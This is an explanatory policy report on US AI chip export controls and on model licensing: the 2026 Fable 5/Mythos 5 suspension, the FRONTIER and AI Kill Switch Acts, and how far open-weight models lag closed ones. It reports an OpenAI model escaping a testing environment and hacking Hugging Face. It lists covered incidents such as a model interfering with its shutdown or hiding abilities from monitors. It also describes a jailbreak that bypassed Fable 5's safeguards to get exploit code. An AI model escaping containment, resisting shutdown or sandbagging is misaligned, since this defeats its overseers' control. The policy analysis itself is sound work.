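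Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are rough. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It had to extrapolate from scattered reports, and its range is wide enough to include both a minor problem and a serious failure of the policy.

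Prosecutions have caught only part of this trade. Introl describes a $160 million smuggling network that relabelled Nvidia chips under a made-up brand, and says the case led to the first conviction for diverting AI hardware. If the chips cost about $30,000 each, the network handled roughly 5,300 of them, or about 4% of the middle estimate for a single year. At the same price, every billion dollars Megaspeed spent would have bought about 33,000 chips, though nobody has established how many of its chips reached China. McGuire considers that last number the most important thing the hearing could have revealed, but Huang didn't provide it.

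### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer doesn't need to smuggle a chip if it can use one in another country over the internet. Senator Tim Scott spoke of reports that Chinese developers were using chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had moved to restrict this practice two weeks earlier. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already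 do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. In H200s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked and share work. Unlinked data centres seem to count separately, so a Chinese developer could rent 700 chips from each of several operators without any of them passing the threshold. As with Category 3 radioactive sources, no single supplier would see the total. Splitting the chips does have a drawback here, though, because chips in unconnected buildings are much less useful for training one large model.

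### Checking where a chip is

An exporter's paperwork shows where a chip was meant to go. Location verification would give some evidence of where it is now. In one common design, a computer at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a code that only that chip can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

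Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 kilometres, which rules out China. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip could be far away or the network could be busy.

The method also can't locate a chip that is still in its box, like the ones Nvidia's staff couldn't inspect, because the chip doesn't reply. Officials would at least know which chips to ask about. Location checks can't detect rented access either, because a chip in Malaysia has the same location whoever is using it.

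The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to track chips. Industry groups have opposed it. But Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a congressional backer of the bill, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In 2025 Nvidia had argued publicly against building "kill switches" and hidden access into chips, saying hackers could exploit them. That argument is good against a switch that lets someone disable a chip remotely, but weaker against a chip that only answers a timed message.

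Nvidia has since introduced its own tracking technology, Fleet Intelligence. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate that the company had deployed it to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". If Nvidia can already do much of this voluntarily, the dispute is more about whether the law should require it and who should see the results than about engineering.

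### The three bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act is one of three bills that Congress has attached to its annual defence bill. McGuire describes the other two. The AI Overwatch Act would write into law for at least 18 months the ban on sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which are older than its extreme ultraviolet machines but can still make fairly advanced chips.

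The negotiators released the final text, which includes all three, on 8 December 2026, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for a final vote. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass it within days. As of 9 December, the bill was not yet law.

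In the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urges Congress to leave out the chip provisions to avoid harming the American industry. The Chinese embassy also objected, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

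The controls appear to have left China with far less computing power than it would otherwise have. IFP estimated in December 2025 that China would make only 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, measured by computing power. It also compared how much newly produced computing power each country would get that year:

| Scenario for 2026 | American advantage | China's share of the two countries' total |
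|---|---|---|
| No exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times | 2% to 5% |
| Unlimited H200 exports | 1.2 to 6.7 times | 13% to 45% |

An organisation with a position in the debate made these forecasts, and the ranges depend on how much Chinese companies would buy and how well American companies can use a faster feature of the newest chips. But even in the most favourable forecast for unlimited exports, China would have more than twice the share it would have under a perfect ban. The actual policy falls between the two scenarios, because BIS caps H200 sales and smugglers bring in some chips.

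Chinese developers have complained of the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Still, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, a much smaller gap than one would expect from the difference in computing power.

Several things could explain how Chinese companies have built good models despite the controls. DeepSeek and its competitors have learned to train good models with less computing power, and developers can also learn from other companies' published research and from stronger models' answers. Chinese companies had chips from before the controls, bought weaker ones legally, and could rent or smuggle others. IFP says they still train their models overwhelmingly on American chips. Their good models are therefore poor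 evidence that Chinese chips have caught up, and better evidence that the controls let chips through or that developers need fewer chips than the policy assumed.

The shortage may also matter more for how widely a country can use and test AI than for the quality of its best model. A country with fewer chips can serve fewer users, run fewer AI agents and try fewer experiments. The controls may be doing well if their purpose is to keep an American lead in all of these, but a lag of months achieves much less if the purpose is to keep China from having any model with a particular dangerous ability.

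### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics of the controls argue that a country that can't buy American chips will put more effort into making its own. In their view, its chip companies gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and the United States eventually loses both the sales and the power to cut off supply. Huang made a related point in his statement to the Senate, that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

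IFP replies that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States did. Chinese regulators have banned imports of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip to help domestic producers, which suggests that Beijing would keep supporting those producers even if Nvidia could sell to China. IFP also argues that a lack of manufacturing capacity limits Chinese chip production, so American chips would add to China's total supply without replacing any Chinese ones.

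This reply is convincing for the next year or two. SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei, can't fill the gap quickly. IFP cites a forecast that its output for Huawei will grow about 2.75 times over 2026, but from a very low base. Huawei doesn't plan to make a chip that matches the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest. Over a decade the critics may be right, because guaranteed demand and fear of being cut off are strong reasons to invest in factories.

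The policy's best answer to that long-term worry is to restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips. The MATCH Act would target the substitute before China has much of it, which the state laws on cold medicines did not do. But the Act's success depends on the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and on how long Chinese engineers take to build comparable machines.

When factories are already full, selling chips to China also directly reduces the supply for American buyers. IFP later calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 newer Blackwell chips, and that the United States would give up 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained. This supports the January 2026 rule's condition about American supply, if BIS can tell when an exporter's certificate is wrong.

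### Building the largest clusters and running a model

Arguments about chip controls often confuse limiting who can train the most advanced models with keeping a small group from using a dangerous one. Training such models takes so many more chips than using one that a control can effectively limit training while doing almost nothing to prevent a small group's use.

Take the model from the start, which needs 6 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. An H200 that achieves 40% of its top speed does about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ a second, so the training takes:

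6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7.6 × 10⁹ seconds on one chip, or about 240 years

A developer with 2,900 chips could finish in a month, while a group with eight would need 30 years. For a model that takes a hundred times as much computing, the group would need 3,000 years.

Running a finished model is mostly a question of whether the weights fit in memory:

chips needed = number of weights × bytes per weight ÷ memory per chip

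DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, according to the title of SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison*. If the model is compressed to half a byte per weight, as is common, the file is 800 gigabytes. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so six can hold the weights, and a standard server with eight has memory left to run the model.

| Task | H200s needed |
|---|---|
| Hold a model with 397 billion weights, such as Qwen 3.5 | 2 (compressed to half a byte per weight) |
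| Hold DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 (compressed), or 12 at one byte per weight |
| Pass the threshold for renting to Chinese companies | About 760 |
| Train the example model in a month | About 2,900 |
| Train a model with 100 times the compute in three months | About 96,000 |
| For comparison: Colossus in June 2025 | About 230,000 chips of several types |

Smuggling 96,000 chips, housing them together and powering them is a large industrial operation that many people would notice, but buying eight is ordinary. Eight chips draw 5.6 kilowatts in total, less than many electric showers, and a group that can't afford them can rent them by the hour. Smaller models need even less hardware. Introl says that two of Nvidia's consumer graphics cards can run a model with 70 billion weights as fast as one H100, the H200's predecessor.

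A government could in theory lower the threshold to cover eight chips. It would then have to license domestic purchases as well as exports, and vet a vast number of universities, hospitals and small companies to find a few dangerous buyers.

The controls can still affect a small group indirectly. A group that can't train an advanced model has to get one from a developer that can. If only a few developers have enough chips, fewer might publish their models' weights or have them stolen. Whether the group gets a model then depends on how those developers release and protect their models.

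## Licensing the release of AI models

A government could take part in that decision by requiring developers to get a licence before they release an advanced model. Congress has never passed such a requirement, but in 2026 the US government made one developer withdraw two models and asked another to delay a launch. People now disagree about whether the country has a licensing system in practice.

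### What a model licence would contain

Licensing AI models would require a rule for which models need a licence, an evaluation, conditions on how the developer stores and provides the model, and a power to revoke the licence. The NRC's licensing of radioactive material has all four parts, but some would be much easier to copy for AI than others.

For radioactive material, the need for a licence depends on the amount, which a buyer knows before ordering and which is a good guide to how badly the source could injure someone. Developers also know their training compute in advance, because they have to plan and pay for it, but it is a poorer guide to danger. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations now would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a licensing threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.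 A developer can also get more capability from the same compute by training its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

The alternative is to test what the model can do, for instance whether it can break into a well-defended network. This is closer to what officials worry about, but they can't test a model before it is trained, and an unskilled tester may miss an ability that a skilled attacker would find. A model can also become more capable after the test if users connect it to better tools, whereas a radioactive source only weakens. It would make sense to use compute to decide which models developers must submit for testing, and the test results to decide how strict the conditions should be.

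A more basic difference is that an NRC reviewer already knows what americium does and has to find out who the applicant is, while officials evaluating AI would know who Google and OpenAI are but not how a new model will behave. A closer comparison is with exit signs, where the NRC evaluates the product instead of the user. That works because exit signs don't respond to instructions. Users can sometimes get round an AI model's safeguards by wording a request in an unusual way, which is known as jailbreaking, so passing one evaluation doesn't prove that a model is safe.

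Conditions on security carry over well. The weights of a closed model are a little like a Category 1 source in a locked room, and a licence could require the developer to check the backgrounds of staff who can reach them, log every access and report any theft. Conditions on access are harder to carry over, because suppliers of Category 1 and 2 sources can check every buyer, but a popular model may have hundreds of millions of users. Developers therefore check requests as well as people, much as DNA suppliers screen orders. They use smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to block requests that look dangerous.

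Revoking a licence works better for a closed model than for radioactive material. A company that loses its NRC licence still has the material until somebody takes it away. A developer can switch off a closed model for every customer within hours, though it can't undo what people have already done with it.

### Early proposals, and China's filing system

Licensing became a prominent idea in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues set out a more cautious version in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.) They proposed safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and ways to enforce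 compliance. Licensing was one of the strongest of these enforcement methods, and they thought it was justified only for the riskiest activities, and only if lighter rules seemed inadequate.

A later Senate bill, which the U.S. Congress did not pass, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and rented computing. By then, critics had objected that established companies would get licences more easily than newcomers. Altman also changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

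China already has something close to a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The official term is "filing", but in practice a company waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept the filing before launching. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. Products that only use an already accepted model go through a lighter registration.

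A technical standard from 2024 set out how companies should test their services. It listed 31 risks, including breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. Companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable.

China's experience is good evidence that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch, but much weaker evidence that reviews keep dangerous abilities from spreading. The tests mostly cover unacceptable content, and the filing requirement applies to public services in China, so it hasn't stopped Chinese developers from publishing their models' weights.

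### Staged access

Developers have also created something like a licence of their own, called staged access. A developer first gives a powerful model to a small group of vetted users, and later admits others or offers them a restricted version. In cybersecurity, the aim is to let defenders find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have similar help.

In April 2026, Anthropic released the first version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, through Project Glasswing. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes Glasswing as a limited-access programme. OpenAI's counterpart is called Daybreak.

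Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company released on 9 June at two levels of access, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its classifiers blocked requests that looked useful for hacking, including many that were probably harmless. In the NRC's terms, Mythos 5 was available under a specific licence and Fable 5 under a general one, which relied on the product being safer rather than on the user being trusted.

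Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September, Fable 5.1 became generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

Staged access is quick to set up and needs no new law, but the company that sells the model also decides whom to trust with it. Customers it turns away cannot appeal to an official, and competing companies don't have to follow the same policy.

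### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences and keep its lead in AI. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to:

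- develop a classified method of measuring models' hacking abilities, and set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a "covered frontier model";
- design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model counted, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

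The same section disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials can't use section 3 to require a licence, but the disclaimer doesn't limit their powers under other laws, such as export controls.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered model, that a major developer could decline to take part, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

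### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

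The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

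There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on such a report. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so anyone who could remove those safeguards completely would have what Anthropic considers the most effective hacking model. Officials may not have known how far the bypass went, and a suspension is easier to reverse than an attack.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It found that several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Before launch, testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying this standard to every developer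 would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

If those tests are right, the directive removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. But it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

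The directive's scope fit the problem poorly, since a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The government probably singled out foreigners because it was using export controls, which don't cover Americans at home.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the whole interruption at 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

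Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises look like licence conditions, but Anthropic made them in private talks over two models it had just had to withdraw, and no published rule sets out what happens if it breaks them.

The episode also made clear that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on:

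- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first of these. A regulator could use a scale like this to decide when to revoke a license, but the companies that sell the models shouldn't be the only ones to write it.

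### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it limited the launch at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, though no law had required OpenAI to wait for approval.

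Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed at White House meetings. The framework exempts open models and covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses it.

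"State of the art" is a strange trigger for a safety review, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid doesn't become safe when a better model comes out. The NRC's thresholds are fixed amounts of material. If Category 1 instead meant the strongest sources anyone currently owned, a source could leave the category because somebody had built a stronger one, even though the first was still just as deadly.

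The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. Two weeks earlier, six companies had signed a separate joint commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) interpreted this commitment to mean that the country would stick to self-regulation.

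### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events add up to a "de facto licensing system". No single step created this system, but after what happened to Anthropic, a developer has good reason to agree when the government asks for a delay. Adam Conner, who wrote both that article and the October one, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president took control of releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the order does disclaim mandatory licensing.

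The administration is right that one essential part of a licence, the default prohibition, is missing, because no American law forbids releasing a new model without permission. But officials forced the withdrawal of two models and delayed the full launch of another, and the power to refuse is the part of a licence that matters most to an applicant. The United States seems to have a discretionary veto over a few companies' closed models, which is close enough to licensing to impose many of the same burdens but lacks most of the usual protections:

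| Mark of a working licence | NRC licence | June directive | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | No | No |
| Known threshold | Yes: an amount for each material | No | No clear definition, according to Axios |
| Reasons for a refusal | Yes, in writing | No details in the letter | None that the public can see |
| Appeal | Yes: a hearing, then the courts | None announced; Anthropic negotiated | None announced |
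| Action before release | Yes | No: three days after | Yes |

The framework improves on the directive in one important way, because a developer can fix a problem before customers depend on the model. But the order contains no provision for an appeal, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce against the government in court.

It is reasonable for officials to keep the exact hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on published tests, and attackers might learn something useful from them. But these risks don't justify hiding the threshold or the procedure. The NRC publishes its thresholds without publishing the layout of each licensee's storeroom.

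The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticises the framework for concealing its criteria and the reasoning behind its decisions. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework. Large companies that have read the rules can prepare for them, while smaller ones have to guess what they are.

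Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model, or approving a favoured company's model while holding up a competitor's. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2026. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a military contract, and if it had published its reasons for the June directive, it would have been easier to tell whether that fight influenced the decision.

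### Legal authority and free speech

The NRC's power to license comes from a statute written for that purpose, while the June directive relied on export control law. That law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which is how the directive could apply to Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

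Using a chatbot may not count as an export. A customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, but the weights stay on the developer's computers. The government could argue that some answers contain controlled technology, which is plausible for working attack code but not for most answers. The AI Diffusion Rule had avoided this problem by controlling the transfer of weights. A judge might also doubt that Congress meant export law to decide which AI products Americans can use, since the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear authority for decisions of great economic and political importance. Anthropic complied, and the government lifted the controls 18 days later, so these questions remain open.

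Export controls may also work less well next time. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A developer that verified its users' nationality could obey the same directive and keep serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

A formal licence would revive the free speech argument from the encryption cases. It is probably strongest for a researcher who wants to publish a method or a set of weights, and weaker for a company that sells access to a service. Congress could make a licence fairer and easier to defend by passing a statute with the clear criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review that the encryption rules lacked.

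A voluntary scheme can still raise First Amendment problems. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech that the government dislikes. A request to delay a model because it can write code for cyberattacks would be easier to defend than a request to change its answers about politics.

### Three proposals in Congress

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have proposed three ways to give officials powers over models.

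#### The FRONTIER Act

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced this bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with support from both parties. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Later modifications count towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The NRC's aggregation rule uses the same idea.

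The duties increase with the developer's size, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

| Developer | Additional duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a covered model | Publish a report on capabilities and risks by the time of release; report serious incidents |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly independent audit |
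| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent in three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The verifiers need a licence, but a developer that meets these duties can release a model without a licence or prior approval. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even before release. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

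These emergency orders come with the protections Anthropic lacked in June. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires written findings and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

The June directive would probably have failed this test if the government had nothing more than the findings Anthropic describes. Finding a few minor software flaws is a long way from $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's point that other models could find the same flaws might have helped less than one would expect, though. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is a general-purpose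 AI model.)

Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order. An administration could still cite other grounds, such as ordinary export control, so the bill might not prevent another directive like the one in June.

The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it makes sense as computing gets cheaper and more harmless models pass 10²⁶. But better training methods could produce dangerous models with less compute, and officials could do nothing about those without a new law.

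#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents.

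The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. If an H200 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours. At the speed assumed earlier for training, that is enough for:

40,000,000 × 3,600 × 7.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ calculations

At that price, the two House bills set nearly the same threshold for models. If rental prices halved, the Kill Switch Act's threshold would rise to about 2.3 × 10²⁶ calculations, although the department would have to review its definitions every year.

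The emergency power applies only after a covered incident. These include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, or doing something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face would have counted. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but the model had left the controlled environment.

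A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

#### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third bill. They had not published its text by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Klobuchar also wanted developers to work with government experts to test their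 models.

The negotiators later came close to an agreement, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted to require companies to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to block models. Its earlier support for such a power depended on the process, so the objection doesn't necessarily contradict that support, but it suggests that agreeing on the details will be hard.

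#### Which would be a licence?

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must do before release | Publish a risk report; larger developers also need a framework and outside assessment | Be able to shut the model down | Design to prevent catastrophe; possibly government testing |
| When officials can intervene | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk, before or after release | After a covered incident | Before release, if they judge the model unsafe |
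| Challenge | Hearing, then court | Request to reconsider, then court | Court |
| A licence? | No | No | Possibly |

The FRONTIER Act resembles the NRC's general licence, because a developer may go ahead under published conditions until an official intervenes. The Kill Switch Act is mainly a way to limit damage. The Senate draft would amount to a licence if developers had to submit each model and wait for an answer. If they could release a model unless officials objected, the government would instead have a veto, which would be useful only if officials learned about dangerous models early enough to block them.

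A shutdown power also works only if the developer still controls the model. According to a news report posted by his office, Rep. Lieu said that the Kill Switch Act as written would not affect open-weight models, and called them "a difficult problem" because the developer can't fix a model that people have already downloaded.

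## Open-weight models: what a licence cannot recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the powers a licence normally relies on, because it can no longer switch the model off, watch for misuse or ban a user. Users can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these losses as permanent. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restrictions, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

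A stolen radioactive source is easier to deal with. It is still one object in one place, and once the police recover it, the danger from it is over. It also weakens. The iridium-192 in the radiography devices stolen in Arizona loses half its strength every 74 days, so a thief who hid it for a year would have about 3% left:

(1/2)^(365/74) ≈ 0.03

A model file doesn't weaken, and somebody who keeps a copy can wait for cheaper hardware or better tools to use with it.

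Permission to publish a model's weights is an unusual licence because revoking it has no effect once the weights are out. Officials can reverse a mistaken refusal a month later, but they can't undo a mistaken approval. They may also have little time to decide. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*), which left eleven days for anyone who wanted to test the model and object.

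### How far open models are behind

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. A longer lag leaves more time to find out what a capability can do before everyone has it.

The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many standard tests into a single score. In October 2025, it measured how long open models had taken to reach the same scores as closed models, counting a statistical tie as catching up. Open models had lagged by about three months on average since January 2023, but the gap varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for a time in 2024.

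Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a slightly different method. For each day of the year so far, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

Two other measurements cover hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks, including one that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released about four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on the networks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at six to seven months on a separate hacking index.

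Finally, a comparison across 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. The questions in eight of the benchmarks weren't public.

| Comparison | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| General index | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 if a tie doesn't count as catching up |
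| Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | Open models from spring 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 rises from four months to six if the open model must outscore the closed one rather than tie with it.

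The choice of test matters even more. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. If so, the gap between open and closed models measured on public benchmarks would be too small. The gap measured on private benchmarks may be somewhat too large, since testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, and some of those hosts run them badly.

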